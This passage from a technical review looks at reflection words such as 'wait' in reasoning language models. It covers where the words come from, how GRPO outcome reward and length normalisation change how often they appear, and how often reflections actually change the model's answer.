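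Fine-tuning on traces has much the same effect. The one exception in that group is NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which begins sentences with "but" and "perhaps" and writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. That is below the cut-off of 0.5 that Kou and colleagues use for the fine-tuned models, but above the 0.05 they use for the zero-RL runs. The contrast between the groups would be just as sharp with a single cut-off. At 0.05, 1 of 18 zero-RL runs and 14 of 14 fine-tuned models would pass, and at 0.5, the counts would be 0 of 18 and 13 of 14.

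### What the comparisons can establish

Kou and colleagues describe their provenance evidence as observational. They compared models that different developers had trained with different data and recipes, so the models differed in more than their use of "wait". Mid-training also raised OLMo-3's score on MATH-500 from 0.1% to 35.7%. A model that can solve almost nothing has little worth checking, so the word may have come with the mathematical ability rather than with the traces. The Qwen2.5 base models count against this explanation, because they solve many of the problems and still almost never write "wait". But the OLMo-3 checkpoints show only the stage of training at which the word appeared, not which documents the model learned it from.

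In a small experiment that tested the effect of the data directly, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't normally write "wait", on correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait,". The model wrote "wait" 1.60 times per 1,000 tokens after training on 64 traces and 7.52 times after training on 512. When they deleted the word from the same traces, the rate stayed at 0.03. A few dozen examples can therefore teach a small model to use the marker. Some reinforcement learning recipes then make an inherited "wait" more frequent, but the one in this experiment eliminated it.

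### The behaviour and the word

Liu and colleagues found Qwen2.5's base models the most reflective of all, while Kou and colleagues classify them as lacking the marker. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but they looked for different words. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list and found "recheck", "rethink" and "try again". Kou and colleagues mainly traced "wait" and found it less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens in each of the three models. Both results can be right, because a model can go back over its work without using "wait".

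Kou and colleagues checked whether other expressions had taken its place after zero-RL. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" were absent or almost absent at the start of sentences, and nearly all the openers they found were "however". Their list did not include "rethink" or "try again", which Liu and colleagues had seen in these models, so their results don't show what happened to those phrases. They acknowledge that they measured the form of the language rather than the behaviour.

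A model can therefore learn to check and correct its reasoning separately from learning to write "wait". OLMo-2 recovered from planted errors early in pretraining but still seldom wrote "wait" by the end of it, and the Mistral model that Zeng and colleagues trained seems to have started checking its reasoning during zero-RL while almost never using the word.

The evidence is thinner for R1-Zero itself. Kou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and did not test DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion. Liu and colleagues did test it, and their printed examples show that it could write both "wait" and "Aha" before DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from it. They give no rate for "wait" because they excluded it from their keywords. In DeepSeek's own count, the word is almost absent early in training and surges after step 8,000. That would fit a rare inherited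 word that training made common, much as in the General-Reasoner exception, though whether such growth amounts to newly learned reasoning is a separate dispute. Counting "wait" in a few million tokens generated by DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero's prompt would show how rare the word was before reinforcement learning.

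## Why does outcome reward make the markers more or less frequent?

"Wait" became common in R1-Zero's responses after step 8,000, although DeepSeek never rewarded the word directly. An outcome reward can change how often a model writes a phrase because training adjusts the probability of every word in a response according to that response's score. Whether the phrase becomes more or less frequent depends largely on whether it appears more in responses that score well or in those that score poorly.

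### One score for the whole response

Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a question, 8 right and 8 wrong. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each right response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty for drift, GRPO adjusts the weights to increase

Σ_i A_i × Σ_t log p(token t of response i, given everything before it)

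The advantage A_i stands outside the inner sum because it is the same for every token. If a phrase appears n_i times in response i, the total push on it is therefore

push = Σ_i A_i n_i

Suppose "let me check" appears once in each of 6 right responses and 2 wrong ones. The push is 6 − 2 = +4. The calculation doesn't depend on what the checks found, so the push would still be +4 if all eight only confirmed what the response already said. If the phrase had appeared once in each of 2 right responses and 6 wrong ones, the push would be −4, even if both checks in the right responses had turned a wrong answer into a right one.

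Luck alone can produce such a result. If 8 of the 16 responses contain the phrase and it is unrelated to correctness, at least 6 of those 8 will be right in about one group in fifteen. Groups where the phrase appears mostly in wrong responses are just as common, so the effect mostly averages out over a long training run.

If "let me check" consistently appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, outcome reward tends to make the phrase more frequent over training, whether or not checking helps. For example, a model may write it mainly after reaching a tidy result, while many of its wrong responses may run out of tokens before reaching any result.

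The +4 is only a first approximation, because it leaves out the pushes on whatever the model wrote instead of the phrase. Suppose the question has a neat solution and a messy one. All 8 right responses take the neat route, where the model writes "let me check" 75% of the time, and all 8 wrong ones take the messy route, where it does so 25% of the time. The phrase then appears in 6 right responses and 2 wrong ones, as before. On the neat route, the update pushes "let me check" up six times and the alternatives up twice. Because probabilities must add up to one, pushes in the ratio 75 to 25 leave probabilities of 75% and 25% unchanged. The pushes on the messy route cancel too. In their March 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues show that, in general, a term that does not depend on which token the model chose has no effect on the average update.

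The phrase still becomes more frequent in this example. The update makes the neat route more likely, and the model writes "let me check" more often on that route. If the model came to take that route every time, the phrase would rise from 50% to 75% of responses, even though the model would be no more likely to check at any given point and the checks would have contributed nothing.

The cancellation is also exact only on average. In a response of several thousand tokens, nearly every context occurs only once, so the result depends on how much the model treats similar contexts alike.

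Kou and colleagues argue that outcome reward strengthens the link between a marker and the useful move that sometimes follows it, rather than the link between an error and the marker. If "wait" sometimes leads to a correction, training reinforces it throughout successful responses, including after steps that were already right. They contrast this with two other accounts. In one, the model gets better at noticing errors and uses the marker to report them. In the other, noisy credit assignment reinforces a word that has no effect, much as B. F. Skinner's pigeons repeated whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived.

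### How GRPO favours long wrong answers

The sum above omits a step in GRPO that divides each response's contribution by the response's length, so the weight on each token is A_i divided by the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues showed that this introduces a bias. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets −0.002 on each token, while one of 2,000 tokens gets only −0.0005, so GRPO penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. For right answers, the bias favors short responses, because an advantage of +1 reinforces each token more when it is spread over 500 tokens than over 2,000.

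Dividing by response length can reverse the push on a phrase. Suppose "let me check" appears once in each of 2 right responses of 500 tokens and once in each of 6 wrong responses of 2,000 tokens. If each right response counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, the push without the division is 2 − 6 = −4. With the division, it is 2 × 0.002 − 6 × 0.0005 = +0.001, so the update makes the phrase more likely even though it appears mostly in wrong responses.

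Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean, and a constant replaces the response's length as the divisor. A single success among 16 responses then gets an advantage of +0.94 instead of +3.87. Dr. GRPO does not address the credit problem, because every token in a response still gets the same advantage.

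Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both algorithms. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter, with similar accuracy. GRPO also lengthened the responses of a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, and Liu and colleagues warn that people could mistake this for the emergence of long reasoning.

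The problem also occurs in PPO code, not just GRPO. PPO's objective does not divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues inspected did. These included the code of two early R1-Zero replications, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The growth in length that these projects reported as a sign of emerging reasoning could therefore be partly a side effect of the code.

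The bias cannot explain all of the growth. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same 500 MATH questions and excluded responses that hit the length limit. The average wrong answer grew from 1,039 characters to 8,206, as the bias predicts. But the average right answer also grew about eightfold, from 621 to 4,965, even though the bias favours shorter right answers. Some of that growth may come from harder questions that only R1-Zero could solve. Longer writing learned from wrong answers may also carry over to right ones, because the model has to write a response before it is marked right or wrong. The other possible explanation is that the extra text helped the model reach right answers, which seems to have happened in at least one task.

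### Retries in the Countdown game

In Countdown, the model gets three or four numbers and has to combine them by arithmetic into an equation that equals a target. In February 2025 Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on this game with GRPO and three levels of reward:

- 0 if a program could not read the answer because of its format
- 0.1 if the answer was readable but wrong
- 1 if it was readable and right

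Response length fell at first and then surged, a pattern that other replications had also seen and attributed to an aha moment. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the rewards. Until step 88, the model mostly learned to get the 0.1 reward, which required it to stop within the token limit and put its answer between the correct tags. Training therefore suppressed long, rambling failures, and the average length dropped sharply. From step 88, the model began to get the full reward by making more attempts at each problem, and its correct answers got longer.

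The standardisation in GRPO helps explain how such a small format reward could dominate. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are unreadable and the other 8 are readable but wrong. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the readable answers had been correct. Now suppose one response is correct, 8 are readable but wrong, and 7 are unreadable. The correct one gets an advantage of +3.79, the readable wrong ones −0.05 and the unreadable ones −0.48. A readable format alone no longer earns a positive advantage, and the correct response gets by far the largest one.

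If that response contains nine failed attempts and a tenth that works, each "let me try again" gets the same +3.79 as the solution. In Countdown, the retries mostly deserve this credit, because the model can check each attempt by calculating the result and comparing it with the target, so extra attempts seldom do harm. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would solve about 65% of problems.

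Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning turns superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection. The base model already retried problems, but many of its retries didn't produce a correct answer, and training made them more likely to do so. The researchers add that the model began to write more superficial self-reflection too, which contributed to the surge in response length.

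This reading of the curves is plausible, but it goes beyond what the researchers measured. They sorted responses by reward and length but did not track how the share of retries that helped changed during training. They also used ordinary GRPO, a month before they published their analysis of its length bias, so that bias may explain some of the surge after step 88. And few mathematics problems let a model test a guess as easily as Countdown does.

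In a second run, on MATH questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses got shorter for about 1,700 gradient steps and then longer. The number of reflection keywords did not follow the same curve, which is a reason not to treat length as a measure of reflection. Liu and colleagues published these results while the run was still in progress, and their keyword list left out "wait", so the results are weak evidence of where the counts would have ended up.

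### Recipes that multiply "wait" and recipes that erase it

Kou and colleagues found that outcome reward does not always make reflection markers more frequent in models that already use them; the effect depends on the training recipe. They measured "wait" per 1,000 tokens to control for response length.

| Starting model | Reinforcement learning | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base | released zero-RL recipe | 4.9 → 12.4 |
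| MiMo-7B base | released zero-RL recipe | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B base | Kou and colleagues' GRPO, no KL penalty | falls to 0.81 of the base rate |
| OLMo-3 7B base | the same, small KL penalty | 0.97 of the base rate |
| OLMo-3 7B, fine-tuned and preference-tuned | released recipe | 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuned to write "wait" | Kou and colleagues' GRPO | 7.52 → 0 |

(The KL penalty is GRPO's penalty for drift.)

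The rate rose most in the OLMo-3 run, reaching 17.0 at step 1,900 before dropping to 12.4 in the final model. In the base model, 89% of occurrences of "wait" took the form "Wait," with a capital and a comma, but by the end of training only 37.5% did. Sentences that began with the marker shrank from about 12 words to 6, and chains such as "Wait, wait" became almost twice as common. On one problem that the model solved both before and after training, it wrote "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens before and 36 times in 2,764 tokens after.

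The size of the increase depends heavily on the sampling temperature. The rise from 4.9 to 12.4 comes from sampling at 1.0. At 0.6, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, against 5.1 for the base model, and 29% of its responses ran into the length limit. At that rate, "wait" makes up more than one token in fourteen, so the model can hardly be starting a new check each time it writes the word.

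Kou and colleagues then trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own GRPO recipe for 400 steps. Without a KL penalty, "wait" became slightly less frequent, whereas at the same step of the released run it was 1.58 times as frequent as in the base model. The starting model and the test were the same, so the difference must come from the training or from chance, since each recipe was run only once.

The version of the run with a small KL penalty is evidence against the idea that the missing penalty made the difference. Its rate was 0.97 of the base rate over all responses and 1.13 over those that finished within the limit, and Kou and colleagues record the outcome as undetermined. A penalty for drift should hold any habit near its starting level, so a figure close to 1 is expected. It does not explain how the released recipe multiplied the word's frequency. Kou and colleagues planned runs that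 varied the KL penalty and the pressure on length, but did not carry them out.

The most surprising result came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which researchers had taught to write "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces. They predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word more common, but after 400 steps it did not appear once in 3 million tokens. Over the same steps, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

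Kou and colleagues tested whether the token limit explained the disappearance of "wait". Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the 3,072-token limit and received no reward, so the word could have disappeared simply because it tended to appear in responses that were cut off. When they repeated the experiment with an 8,192-token limit and counted only finished responses, the rate of "wait" still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01. They conclude that training penalised the marker itself and not only long responses.

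That conclusion may be a little too strong. About 23% of the fine-tuned model's responses still reached the higher limit, so the pressure on length was weaker but not gone. A comparison model, fine-tuned on the same traces with "Next," in place of "Wait,", also lost most of its new habit, keeping only 12%. Training seems to have removed much of the style that fine-tuning added, and to have removed "wait" more completely than a neutral word.

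The neat and messy routes may explain this. After light fine-tuning, the model may have had two ways of answering: its original short style, and a new style full of "wait" that often ran on or got stuck in loops. If the short style succeeded more often, reward would have made "wait" less frequent along with the new style. In OLMo-3, which learned from many more thinking traces during mid-training, the responses with "wait" may have been correct more often. This explanation fits the table, but nobody has tested it. Anyone with the responses from a training run could do so by comparing how often "wait" appears in right and wrong answers to the same question.

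### Habits from pretraining

An experiment that did not involve reflection supports the idea that training selects a whole style, along with the words that belong to it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. The data included worked solutions in three recognisable formats, two that used code and one in ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

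The models quickly settled on one format and largely dropped the others. In the main example, a model with 150 million parameters did so during its first pass through the questions, when its accuracy also rose most. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats.

Training usually converged on the format that was most accurate at the start, even if another was more common. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and ended up using the second almost exclusively. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, the model converged on that one instead, although it was less accurate, and overall accuracy fell. Models with a billion parameters tended to converge on ordinary language, whereas smaller ones had converged on code.

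The same outcome reward can amplify different habits depending on the model's size and pretraining mix, and sometimes it amplifies the worse habit. If "wait" belongs to one of several solution styles, its frequency could rise or fall with that style, regardless of what effect the word itself has.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points.

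In these runs, the model increasingly used "code reasoning", writing Python to work through a problem without being able to run it. Before training, about 65% of its answers contained code reasoning, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training on spurious rewards, over 90% of its answers contained it. Most of the Llama and OLMo-2 models tested gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

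Random rewards should cancel out on average, so something else must push the model in a consistent direction. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this push to clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability relative to its old value. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can gain up to 10 percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 points. Tokens that are already likely can therefore gain more probability, which reinforces the model's strongest habits.

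Other researchers dispute this explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping effect is too small to act as a useful signal, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama models too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, says Qwen may also have seen the test before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The review treats the question as open. The effect also looks less specific to Qwen than it did, since *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used coin-toss rewards to raise an OLMo-2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, on prompts that combined a general mathematics instruction with random tokens.

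None of these experiments counted "wait", but random rewards could serve as a control for the experiments that did. All of Kou and colleagues' runs rewarded correct answers. If someone trained the OLMo-3 base with the released recipe but random rewards, and "wait" still became more than twice as common, the increase could not be due to checks that led to right answers.

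## How often does a reflection change the answer?

Outcome reward can reinforce a check that found nothing, so a model may learn to write many checks that fix few errors. Researchers measure this by comparing the model's answer before and after each reflection. They agree that most reflections leave the answer unchanged. It is less settled whether the rest do more good than harm, and the result depends a good deal on what counts as the model's answer halfway through a response.

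### The first answer and the last

Kang and colleagues compared eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (an easier competition), Olympiad Bench and MATH-500. Each model wrote 3,427 responses, more than half of them to the 60 AIME problems, which it answered 32 times each. The researchers classified every reflection by the candidate answers before and after it.

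Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the earlier answer. Usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another or a right answer with a wrong one.

The models produced between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer, according to the paper's main text (the token counts in the appendix give about 15% to 41%). This text raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the strongest of the eight models, got 89.1% of its first answers and 90.6% of its final answers right, and produced about 30% of its tokens after the first answer.

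Kang and colleagues also tried removing the reflections, by training a small model to detect the first candidate answer as Qwen3-8B wrote it and ending the reasoning there. Token use fell by 29.9% and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. This 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5 points that reflection seemed to add for this model, so the before-and-after comparison probably measures a real contribution. A second small model, which predicted from the question alone whether reflection would help, reduced the loss to 2.9 points by letting some responses continue to the third candidate answer.

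### Why so few reflections can be corrective

A corrective share under 2% sounds like almost complete failure, but most of these reflections had nothing to correct. Suppose a model writes 100 responses, gets the first answer right in 80, and reflects three times in each. If it corrected every error perfectly, it would fix 20 answers in 300 reflections. Only 6.7% of its reflections would be corrective. In general, for a model that fixes each wrong answer once and never spoils a right one,

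highest corrective share = (share of first answers that are wrong) / (reflections per response)

When a model reflects more often, the maximum share of its reflections that can change the answer is lower, even if it catches every error. Restated answers lower this maximum further, because Kang and colleagues count each one as a new candidate.

The share of wrong first answers that the model later repairs is more informative. The published accuracies are enough to calculate a net version:

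net share repaired = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100% − first accuracy)

It is a net figure because any right answers that the model spoiled have already lowered the final accuracy. The true share of repaired answers can be higher but not lower. Pooling the eight models gives these results:

| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Reflections per response | Highest possible corrective share | Net share of wrong answers repaired |
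|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2.7 | 9.9% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 2.4 | 15.6% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 3.6 | 3.2% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 3.8 | 8.1% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 4.6 | 2.0% | 42% |

On MATH-500, only 2% of reflections would be corrective even if the models fixed every wrong first answer. The gains on AIME 2025 and MATH-500 both imply that between 0.8% and 0.9% of reflections were corrective, but the models fixed 5% of their wrong first answers on AIME 2025 and 42% on MATH-500. The corrective share therefore doesn't show how often the models fix a wrong first answer.

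Some of the 42% may come from extraction errors, since human readers rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates. Only 9% of first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so a few badly extracted answers could make up much of that 9%, and each would look like a repair once the model stated its answer properly. Extraction errors are less likely on AIME, where answers are always whole numbers, and the repair rates there are low. It's also possible that errors on MATH-500 are more often slips the model can catch by rechecking, while errors on AIME more often come from a wrong approach.

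Averaged over the five benchmarks, the net share repaired ranges from 7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 19% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose between the first and final answer in 35 of the 40 model-benchmark pairs, stayed the same in two and fell in three. So reflection after an answer usually helps these models, but on the hardest problems it corrects almost none of the wrong answers.

### Corrections before the first answer

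These figures exclude corrections made before the first candidate answer. On AIME 2024, the eight models wrote an average of 5,800 to 12,500 tokens before that point, so the figures could miss many corrections.

Models do backtrack before their first candidate answer. According to *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), the first backtrack in AIME 2024 responses typically came after about 2,000 words in correct responses and about 3,000 in incorrect ones, under one of the study's criteria. Two thousand words is very roughly 2,700 tokens, which is well before the first candidate usually appears in Kang and colleagues' data. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different models.

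Long and colleagues looked at checks throughout the response, including those on intermediate results. They divide reflections into "rethinks", which change the strategy, and "rechecks", which test something the model has already derived. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of reflective steps. GPT-5 judged that about 85% to 95% of the rechecks had not found and fixed an error. In the sample that a human expert also labelled, 54 of 482 rechecks (11%) were corrective.

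They call the other rechecks confirmatory. GPT-5 was instructed to use this label when the earlier result was right, but also when the recheck missed a real error, tested the wrong thing or introduced a new mistake. Without knowing how many of the checked results were wrong, we can't tell from the 85% to 95% figure whether the models are bad at finding errors or make few errors.

The share also depends on the sample. In a separate pool of 10,000 rechecks that Long and colleagues built from older competition problems, GPT-5 labelled about 30% as necessary, meaning that the recheck found an error or corrected a result. The problems, the prompt and the filtering all differed, and any of them could explain the gap.

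Even a 10% success rate per check can be useful when a model checks often. If each response contains ten rechecks, each with an independent 10% chance of fixing something, 65% of responses will contain at least one correction (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real corrections probably cluster in the responses with the most errors, so the true figure would be lower.

An intervention by Long and colleagues supports this. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, they inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. Responses became 11% to 13% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They also tried suppressing a recheck only if similar ones in the pool had rarely found anything. Responses were then about 8% to 9% shorter, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. Models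 could evidently skip many of these checks with little loss of accuracy, but skipping all of them removed some useful ones.

Both research groups found more reflection on easier problems. For every model Long and colleagues tested, the proportion of reflective steps was highest on MATH-500. Kang and colleagues' models averaged 4.6 reflections per response on MATH-500 and 2.4 on AIME 2025, although two of the eight, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b, reflected slightly less on MATH-500. If models reflected mainly when they were likely to be wrong, they should reflect more on harder problems. The extra reflection on easier problems also lowers the overall share of reflections that correct an answer, because so many of them follow answers that are already right.

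### When reflection spoils a right answer

A reflection can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, saw this happen while applying zero-RL to the base model Qwen2.5-32B. In some responses, the model reached the right result, then reflected unnecessarily and changed it. The team called this an "oops moment", in contrast to DeepSeek's aha moment. In one example, the model writes "Wait, let me double check...", brings in irrelevant conditions about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs", and answers 15. In another, it begins "However, re-examining the problem..." and answers 17. Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern, the third of their four, in a base model a year earlier, whereas Qwen Pilot found it in a model trained on outcome reward. Qwen Pilot calls the phenomenon prevalent, but two examples aren't enough to establish how often it happens.

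Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the rate in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on MATH-500. Every 512 tokens, they copied the unfinished response, ended the reasoning in the copy and forced an answer. From each response, they took the first point within 2,048 tokens where the forced answer was right. This gave 379 points, and they sampled four new continuations from each. They chose the points without looking at how the original response ended.

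Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original response had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% at the others. Oops moments therefore occur in this model, but they are uncommon and recur on the same problems.

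The 3.6-point loss covers only responses that already had a right answer, so it doesn't show that further reasoning is harmful overall. Zhou and colleagues also followed responses that were still running after 2,048 tokens. Over the next 2,048 tokens, their forced answers improved by a net 8.5 points in the 1.5B model and 20.0 points in a 7B model. Some of that improvement comes from solving the problem for the first time rather than from reflection.

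Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They made the models answer after every line of reasoning and counted a response as harmful overthinking if any of these answers was right but the final one was wrong. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, this happened on 22.1% of questions for Qwen3 and 20.3% for Intern-S1, another reasoning model. On AIME 2025, the rate was 33.3% for both models.

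This method gives a model many chances to be right by luck. A model that guessed independently at ten points on a question with four options would have a 94% chance of picking the right option at least once (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and responses on GPQA averaged more than 100 lines. Real forced answers are not independent guesses, and Caldarella and colleagues point out that on their image-based benchmarks the rate was higher for open questions (24%) than for multiple choice (11%), the opposite of what guessing would produce. But the open questions may also have been harder. If a model wavers between two answers for a hundred lines and ends on the wrong one, most people would not say that it had found the right answer and then lost it.

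*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reduces the effect of chance by sampling 16 forced answers at each position in six models. Later stretches of reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged. When accuracy did change, decreases became more common relative to increases, and in some late stretches decreases outnumbered increases.

The result hardest to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' is in *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which compared the first solution in a response with the later ones, excluding cases where both were right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 79.1% of the remaining cases stayed wrong, 15.5% went from right to wrong and 5.4% went from wrong to right. On both AIME 2025 and GPQA, all five models tested went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

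Kang and colleagues tested the same model on the same competition and found that 32.1% of its first answers were wrong. If that also held in Jiang and colleagues' sample, their percentages would mean that later solutions changed about 6% of all answers from right to wrong and about 2% from wrong to right, a net loss of 4 points. Kang and colleagues measured a gain of 2.9 points. The two groups probably measured different things. A model can write a wrong alternative solution, reject it and return to its first answer, and a comparison between solutions could count that as harm even though the final answer is right. Comparison with the final answer is the better way to judge whether reflection improves what the user receives.

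### What a confirming check is worth

A check that leaves the answer unchanged can still help someone decide whether to rely on that answer, if the check could have exposed an error. Suppose 80 of 100 first answers are right, and a check exposes 60% of the wrong ones without rejecting any right ones. All 80 right answers pass, along with 8 of the 20 wrong ones. An answer that passes is then right 80 times out of 88, or 91% of the time, compared with 80% before the check. If the check could not expose any errors, the figure would stay at 80%.

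Many checks may do little to change the answer. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, checks after an answer mostly repeat the earlier reasoning, and a model that repeats the same steps is likely to repeat the same mistake. Researchers need experiments that alter the written steps to find out which checks the answer depends on.

Some evidence suggests that continued reasoning can protect a right answer. At 90 of their points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and gave a wrong answer. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it was right 32.2% of the time. When they let it continue, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. However, the model had started with a right answer and could still read the lines leading up to it, which may have made recovery easier.

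### What models learn from reflective text

If reflections seldom correct anything, it is odd that models improve when developers train them on responses full of reflections. Kang and colleagues investigated this by fine-tuning two ordinary chat models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on responses from which they had removed different amounts of reflection:

1. They collected correct responses to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, and separately from DeepSeek-R1, keeping those in which the right answer appeared more than six times as a candidate.
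2. They cut each response after its first, second, and so on up to its sixth candidate answer, and had the original model write a final answer from there.
3. They reduced the six resulting datasets to the same size, 28 million tokens.
4. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset and measured the accuracy of its first and final answers.

With Qwen3-8B's responses, training on text cut at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised accuracy by 4.05 points, averaged over the two models. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response. The length of their reasoning before the first answer hardly changed. With DeepSeek-R1's responses, the gain was 3.8 points, of which corrections accounted for 1.15, or about 30%.

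Fine-tuning the models on more examples of successful correction did not help them correct themselves either. Kang and colleagues took about 6,000 problems for which they had both a response containing a correction and one that only confirmed right answers, and varied the training mix from all of one kind to all of the other. Across these mixes, accuracy differed by no more than 1.7 points for either model, with no trend, and the chance that a wrong candidate answer would be followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%.

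Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points in a 7B model and 4.6 in a 32B model, while the contribution of reflections grew by 0.1 and 0.3.

They hypothesise that reflections show a model several ways of approaching the same problem, which helps it generalise and get new problems right the first time. This fits poorly with the finding that checks after an answer mostly repeat earlier reasoning. The datasets also differed in number of questions and example length. To keep the token counts equal, the dataset cut at the sixth candidate had 3,405 questions, with examples of roughly 8,200 tokens, while the one cut at the first had 6,754, with examples of roughly 4,100. Training on longer text might help by itself, but having fewer questions would more likely hurt, which makes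 the gain more impressive.

Two more datasets would separate these explanations. One would replace the reflections with reworded repeats of the first solution, at the same length. The other would present each different approach from the reflections as a separate short response that stops at its first answer. If variety helps, the second dataset should keep most of the gain and the first should lose it. If the first did just as well, the benefit would come from length or repetition.

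## Are responses that contain reflection more accurate?

One approach is to compare the accuracy of whole responses with and without reflection, which is simpler than finding and comparing a model's answers before and after each reflection. Researchers who do this usually find that responses with reflection are less accurate, sometimes by a wide margin. This doesn't show that reflection makes responses worse, because a model may reflect most when a problem is hard or an attempt is already failing.

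### Early comparisons

In February 2025, Liu and colleagues counted reflection keywords in responses from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found most of them in wrong responses at every temperature. They concluded that base models are prone to superficial self-reflection. But the model solves only 33.0% of MATH-500 with the same prompt template, according to their March paper, so even keywords placed at random would fall mostly in wrong responses. The count also includes every repetition, so a single wrong response that keeps repeating "let me recheck" can add dozens of keywords.

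The March paper has a better test, run on R1-Zero itself. Liu and colleagues took the MATH questions where at least one of eight responses contained reflection. For each one, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

That is close to what you'd expect if reflection made no difference, but the test could easily miss a small benefit. Suppose 10 of the 100 responses reflect, and the other 90 are right 80% of the time. Even if reflection raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, chance variation in the group of 10 would hide the gain on about a third of the questions. Liu and colleagues conclude only that reflection does not necessarily imply higher accuracy, and add that it might still help a model explore during training.

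Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *EDGE-GRPO*, found that responses containing reflection were more accurate than other responses for some models and less accurate for others. They gave each model 1,560 mathematics problems from five tests and searched the responses for 15 phrases such as "double-check" and "reconsider", but not "wait". The last column is calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Training | Right, with a phrase | Right, without | Responses with a phrase |
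|---|---|---|---|---|
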